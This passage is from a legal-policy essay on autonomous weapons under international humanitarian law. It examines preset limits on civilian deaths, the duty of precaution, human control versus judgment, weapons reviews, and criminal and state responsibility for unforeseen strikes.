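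The legal danger arises when the military advantage of destroying a target falls after the limit on civilian deaths is set. Suppose a commander sets a limit of three civilian deaths per tank while battalion A is overrunning his troops. By evening the battalion has run out of fuel and its commander is negotiating a surrender. The weapon finds one of the tanks beside a farmhouse with three people inside. The old limit would still permit the weapon to fire, even though destroying the tank would now achieve very little.

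The bridging vehicle and tanks in Ford's examples gain value, so the examples don't directly address this danger. He does note elsewhere that a change in advantage can require a force to call off an attack. Counting tanks could even make the problem worse, because as the enemy collapses, the weapons would detect fewer surviving tanks and assign each one a higher value.

Treating each tank in A as three times as valuable also assumes that destroying the last battalion is worth as much as destroying all three was at the start. Each tank becomes three times as large a share of the surviving force, but that force is only a third of its original size. The assumption might be true if the last battalion is about to break through, but it is plainly false if the crews are about to surrender.

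A safer design would lower the limit as the weapon's last update gets older, and reduce it to zero after a fixed time. A weapon that lost contact with its operators would then be more restricted in what it could attack. It would miss some lawful targets as a result, and a commander would have to accept that before launch.

### Can a person delegate the comparison?

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that the comparison is inherently human because people partly set the values of civilian lives and military objectives when they make the judgment. He concludes that the law imposes a duty to deliberate as well as to reach the right result. In his view, even a machine that measurably outperformed people should only advise the person who decides. A 2022 draft resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe likewise described proportionality as a matter of values and interpretation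 rather than numbers.

Schmitt and Thurnher doubt that machines will soon be able to assess military advantage robustly on their own. They propose that people set limits in advance. A person would decide how many civilian deaths are generally acceptable for destroying a tank, and the weapon would not exceed that number. The limit would have to be either very conservative or adjustable. They suggest one civilian per tank is generally reasonable during intense fighting. If the situation did not justify even one death, the commander would not use a weapon whose limit he couldn't adjust.

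They expect later systems to adjust the limit themselves. Software might raise it for a tank in a large concentration, or change it depending on whether the tank is heading toward or away from the front. They answer the objection that no program could foresee every situation by arguing that a soldier can't either, and that the law requires both only to be reasonable.

Their proposal keeps a human decision but makes it earlier. Asaro's position implies that this is not enough, since someone who approves one death per tank has thought about tanks in general and not about the person beside a particular tank. The ICRC also says that people cannot delegate decisions about whether an attack is lawful to machines. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, disagrees. He reads Article 57 as prescribing an analysis, which a machine may one day perform as well as a person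 or better.

Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which fits people better than software. But it doesn't specify how closely they must have considered each strike. A preset limit on civilian harm is easiest to defend on a short mission in a small area, where the commander can foresee roughly what the weapon will encounter. The longer the mission, the less the commander's decision reflects the circumstances of the actual strike.

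Asaro's alternative, using the machine as an adviser, has problems too. If Bloomberg's account of Minab is right, the people in charge relied too heavily on the system meant to help them. It may also be hard to establish afterwards what part a machine played. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a US military spokesperson as having "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes used AI.

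### Who sets the exchange rate?

Ford says that the weapons in his tank battle would carry a value for the tanks in each battalion. Those values rank the tanks against one another, but a weapon also needs an exchange rate between military advantage and civilian lives to judge how many civilian deaths a tank is worth. Ford does not say who should set that rate. Schmitt and Thurnher do offer a figure, but they don't derive it from anything, and they admit that choosing one is very subjective.

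Even at their cautious figure of one civilian per tank, the three weapons could kill 174 civilians while destroying the three battalions, and no single strike would exceed the limit. Whether anyone must judge the total harm depends on what counts as one attack. Several states hold that military advantage should be assessed for an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that serve a common objective, such as destroying an air-defense system, but otherwise wants each strike judged separately. It also recommends limiting the number of strikes in an operation, which would cap the total harm under either view.

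An engineer would also have to decide whether "one civilian" means an average or a maximum. Suppose a tank stands beside a bus that has a 10% chance of holding ten people and is otherwise empty. The average harm is one death, so the weapon may fire if "one civilian" is an average but not if it is a maximum.

The commander is the obvious person to make these choices because he knows the battle and is responsible for the attack. But a manufacturer may have built some of them into the software years earlier, and a government may want one rate for all its forces. The commander could then launch a weapon without knowing how many civilian deaths it is programmed to allow.

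## What must a commander do, and when is a commander liable?

A commander who doesn't know how many civilian deaths a weapon's software allows will find it hard to show that he took proper care in launching it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Ford takes this to mean the commander who orders the weapon's activation and the staff who plan its use and carry out his order. That doesn't include the programmer who set the limit years earlier, so the commander has to find out what the limit is.

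Ford places the duty of constant care on commanders and planners at the tactical level, where units do the fighting, because they control the force and have the intelligence to tell whether it is taking care. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack extends to higher levels of command, because it applies to anyone with the authority to stop the attack and the information that shows it should stop. Suppose a division headquarters learns that refugees have moved into the area where a battalion's weapon is searching for targets. The battalion commander may not know this, so the division has to call off the weapon or tell him to do so.

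### From activation to impact

The treaty does not define "constant care", but Ford reads the words as requiring more than a single check. It would not be enough to take care at launch and then ignore the weapon while it loiters for months.

US targeting doctrine has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Before engaging, staff check whether the target is still operational, whether attacking it is lawful and what is near it. In an ordinary strike, they already have a particular target in mind. A loitering weapon may take off before anyone has found a target, so nobody can make these checks at launch, and a person or a machine has to make them later.

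Ford holds that if a cruise missile has a video feed and an abort function, its operator must watch the feed and abort if the balance between harm and advantage changes significantly. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the duty to cancel binds only people with the "authority and practical possibility" to do so. On that reading, a force could avoid the duty by buying weapons without a data link, a problem Ford does not pursue. Article 57 also requires attackers to choose their weapons with a view to limiting civilian harm, so a commander who leaves a suitable linked version in storage may be in breach. That requirement doesn't solve the problem if his army owns only the unlinked version.

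### Can the weapon take the precautions itself?

Ford's most contested claim is that the weapon may carry out the precautions analysis itself. He finds "nothing legally objectionable" in this, provided the commander is reasonably certain the weapon will do so properly. The ICRC holds that people are obliged to make these judgments and cannot delegate them to a machine.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a commander can delegate a task and still owe the duty. For example, he may send a scout to check whether a building is empty, but he is at fault if he knows that the scout has poor eyesight. The same applies if a camera on a weapon does the checking. Ford's condition fits this reading, since it concerns what the commander knows and places no obligation on the machine.

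But a scout reports back before the commander decides. Ford's weapon need not report back, so the commander's last decision may predate the facts that matter. This objection is serious when the weapon has to judge whether three deaths would be excessive, but much weaker when it only has to confirm that its target is a tank.

Ford also doesn't say whether the commander must be reasonably certain about each attack or about the whole mission. As an illustration not taken from Ford, suppose a weapon gets the precautions analysis right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one error is about 5% over five attacks and about 87% over 200. A commander could therefore be confident about each strike and still expect the mission to include an unlawful one. Real errors would tend to cluster, because a weapon that misjudges one building will probably misjudge similar ones.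 Limiting the number of strikes before a person reviews the results would help with both accumulating and clustered errors.

### What counts as control

Ford thinks the law already requires some human control. Article 51 forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and he treats "directed" as a synonym for "controlled". A commander also can't cancel an attack he has no way to influence.

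Legally, it makes no difference whether people control a weapon by hand or through software. A mortar crew aims its weapon physically, while the operator of a Phalanx sets the criteria for firing and lets the system apply them. Ford counts both as control, as long as the software can express the necessary limits and works with reasonable certainty in the environment where it is used.

Ford sets two preconditions. The first is that the operator must have the skill to use the weapon, including a sense of how predictable and accurate it is. Ford cites a RAND study of Patriot air-defense crews, in which soldiers with higher test scores lost fewer of the assets they were defending, destroyed more hostile aircraft and wasted fewer missiles. He infers that such crews are also less likely to hit a civilian aircraft. That is plausible, but the results he quotes don't measure hits on civilian aircraft.

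The other precondition is a usable interface that conveys the operator's goals to the machine and the machine's goals to the operator. Ford cites airline accidents of the 1990s in which the crew was trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was trying to abort the landing.

If both preconditions hold, the commander can control the weapon's effects and where and when it operates. He might choose a 500-pound bomb over a 1,000-pound one, draw a boundary on the map, or let the weapon operate only during set hours.

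Ford says that a user can't exert control over a weapon that is out of communication or too far away, yet he also says that programming controls a cruise missile a thousand miles from its target. The sensible way to reconcile these inconsistent claims is that programming controls the weapon based on the facts known at launch, while a data link lets the commander respond to later changes. A short flight to a fixed point may need only programming, but a patrol lasting months will usually need a data link as well.

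### "Control" or "judgment"?

Diplomats debate this in terms of "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. At the 2016 Geneva meeting, the US delegation called the phrase subjective and unclear and preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". It argued that the relationship between people and machines extends throughout a weapon's development and use, not just the decision to engage a target.

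"Control" raises the question of whether a commander can still affect the weapon after launch, while "judgment" can refer to a decision that he or a designer made beforehand. The American phrase, which uses "judgment", therefore fits more easily with a weapon that operates alone. But it is no clearer, because "appropriate" is as subjective as "meaningful".

States' vocabulary is converging faster than their views on what a commander must do. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, reports that 42 states supported "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Australia was not among them. Britain criticized the phrase in 2016, and its 2024 policy calls for "appropriate human oversight". But its wider doctrine now refers to meaningful human control achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement".

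The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, which Ford read in its 2012 version. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* replaced that version on 25 January 2023 and kept the phrase. Under the policy, weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, but a person doesn't have to approve each strike.

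Several of its other requirements match Ford's account of control. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for more input. The interface must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases or ships by shooting at incoming weapons are exempt from this extra approval.

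In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 text as the latest. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

Congress has also taken up the phrase. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, monitoring data for controllers and records of how the weapon selected its targets. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* finds that the defense bill does not specify what human judgment would involve. Both descriptions can be right, because a stop button gives an operator the chance to exercise judgment without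 settling how much he must know or how long he must think before deciding not to press it.

### What a commander learns from a weapons review

Ford says that a commander who didn't build the weapon must base his reasonable certainty on knowledge from the weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires treaty parties to review new weapons. The law bans weapons outright if they cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or if nobody can aim them or control their effects. Ford thinks autonomy alone doesn't put a weapon in either group. The harder task is to establish how the weapon will behave in its expected use.

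Much of the software learns from examples. Developers might feed it millions of pictures of tanks, and it adjusts itself to become more accurate. If they label trucks as tanks, it will learn to confuse the two. Less obviously, if every picture shows a tank among trees, the software may learn to treat the trees as part of what identifies a tank, and fail to recognize one in the desert. Ford stresses that the fault lies in the training, so such a weapon is not malfunctioning.

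In his example the weapon fails to recognize a lawful target, which is more a military problem than a legal one. The same fault could also endanger civilians. If the software has learned to associate trees with tanks, it may mistake a logging truck in a forest for a tank. Testers would need to test it on trucks in woods as well as tanks in deserts.

Ford wants reviewers to state the circumstances for which they approved the weapon, and which tasks belong to people and which to the system. The lawyers involved should understand the tests or work alongside people who do. He recommends reviews before development, before fielding and as users report back. The Department of Defense similarly requires senior officials to approve a weapon again if changes to its algorithms, targets or environment take it outside the original approval.

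This is hardest to apply to a weapon that keeps learning in the field. Ford tells reviewers to ask whether a weapon does this, and whether all weapons of the same type have had identical training. If a weapon has been learning for two years since its last review, the commander's test results are for an earlier version of its software.

### Activated in January, fired in April

Ford then considers a case in which a commander activates an anti-aircraft weapon in January and it shoots down a civilian airliner in April. To convict the commander of the war crime of willful killing, a prosecutor would have to prove that the commander caused the deaths and had the required state of mind.

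Causation is clear if an operator launches a missile that destroys an airliner ten seconds later. Ford finds it equally clear if someone programmed the April weapon to shoot down the first airliner it encountered. If the weapon selected the airliner from among many targets, he thinks the answer depends on whether the software could tell civilian aircraft from military ones and how accurately, whether the commander understood its limits, and whether testers had tried it in the same environment.

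Most of those questions are really about fault. A soldier who lays a mine in January has surely caused the death of a person who steps on it in April. The comparison is imperfect because a mine doesn't choose among targets, but the anti-aircraft weapon would not have fired if the commander had not activated it. The delay matters mainly because it affects what the commander could foresee.

In January the commander usually won't know that a particular airliner will be there in April. Ford says that without intent, criminal liability requires more than simple negligence. The conduct must be grossly or culpably negligent, meaning "blatantly at odds with the prescribed standards". He also says the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, appears to require a higher degree of fault for crimes such as willful killing and intentionally attacking civilians. Even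 gross negligence might therefore not lead to a conviction at the court.

Much depends on the review and on care after launch. Suppose, though Ford does not, that the reviewers approved the weapon only for airspace closed to civilian traffic.

- The commander reads the review and activates the weapon in open airspace anyway. This looks like culpable negligence.
- The airspace is closed in January but reopens in March. His original decision was sound, and the case turns on whether he knew of the reopening and left the weapon running.
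- The commander follows the review, but it wrongly states that the weapon shuts down outside the closed zone. If he had no reason to doubt it, he is probably not guilty of a crime.

In the last case the fault may lie with developers or reviewers, who are hard to prosecute. War crimes require an armed conflict, and development often happens in peacetime. Ford cites Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, who found no international war crimes case that supported liability for acts committed before a conflict began. Aiding and abetting requires knowledge that the help will assist a crime, so an engineer who was only careless would not be liable for that either. Ford sees a better case against commanders and planners who deploy a weapon together while knowing that it can't reliably distinguish civilians. If its use then results in a war crime, they could arguably be co-perpetrators.

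### Can a machine be a subordinate?

Military law has another way to reach people who did not commit a crime themselves. Command responsibility makes superiors liable for their own failure to deal with the crimes of subordinates. Ford takes its three elements from the Yugoslavia tribunal's Čelebići case:

- The superior had command or control over the subordinates who committed serious violations.
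- He knew, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit them or had done so.
- He failed to take reasonable and necessary measures to prevent the violations or punish the offenders.

Ford asks whether an autonomous weapon could count as the subordinate. He notes that one dictionary definition covers a "thing", and that the tribunals have let prosecutors identify offenders by their military unit without naming them. The second point barely supports his argument, because a unit is made up of people and the rule only spares the prosecutor from naming each one.

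Ford finds a stronger obstacle in the requirement of effective control. A superior must be able to prevent or punish crimes, and a sufficiently autonomous system may not obey. Deploying such a system could make the commander individually responsible, but it would "sever" the relationship that command responsibility requires. Ford also states that a machine is not a subordinate under the Geneva Conventions or their protocols. Yet he says that a commander would have the required knowledge if told that the weapon could not reliably distinguish civilians, and that testing and monitoring could count as measures to prevent violations.

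Ford's later statement about machines is the better view, because punishing a machine makes no sense and a machine lacks the guilty mind needed for the underlying crime. His points about knowledge and testing are still useful for judging the commander's own conduct. Command responsibility also applies as usual among the people involved. If a captain knowingly launches a weapon that can't distinguish civilians, and his colonel knows and does nothing, the colonel can be liable because the captain is his subordinate.

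### Does state responsibility close the gap?

Human Rights Watch has long argued that autonomous weapons leave a gap in accountability. One of the main reasons to hold individuals responsible is to deter others, and nobody can deter a weapon. In the airliner case with the faulty review, nobody is clearly punishable under Ford's own account of criminal law.

Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Ford suggests that an activated weapon might count as an "entity" the state has empowered to exercise governmental authority. The state would then be responsible even for acts nobody foresaw, because the articles cover agents who exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

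Calling a weapon an entity seems strained and unnecessary. The armed forces are already organs of the state, so their use of a weapon is the state's conduct, whether the weapon is a rifle or an autonomous drone. This simpler argument supports the same conclusion Ford reaches on attribution.

Attribution is only half of the test, because the act must also breach the state's obligations. Whether an attacker has breached the targeting rules generally depends on what he could reasonably expect. If the reviewers tested the weapon well, the commander used it properly and a freak fault brought down the airliner, the state may not have breached those rules. Ford's claim that responsibility extends to unanticipated acts is therefore right about attribution, but such acts aren't always wrongful. A breach is easier to establish when the review was bad, since the state itself has a duty to review its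 weapons.

A state that commits a breach must stop the wrongful conduct and make full reparation. That could matter more to the victims' families than convicting one officer. But it leaves the officer unpunished, and Ford concedes that jurisdictional problems would hinder cases in both the International Court of Justice and domestic courts.

The gap may also be widening. Ford's examples have one commander and one moment of activation, but when software combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, dozens of people may each contribute a small part of a decision without any of them being grossly negligent. CSIS argues that such software should itself count as a weapon system. The Cove notes NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply", but somebody still has to name the responsible person before launch. The target-selection records in the Senate bill would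 also help, because an investigator could use them to check whether the weapon followed its settings and who had chosen them.
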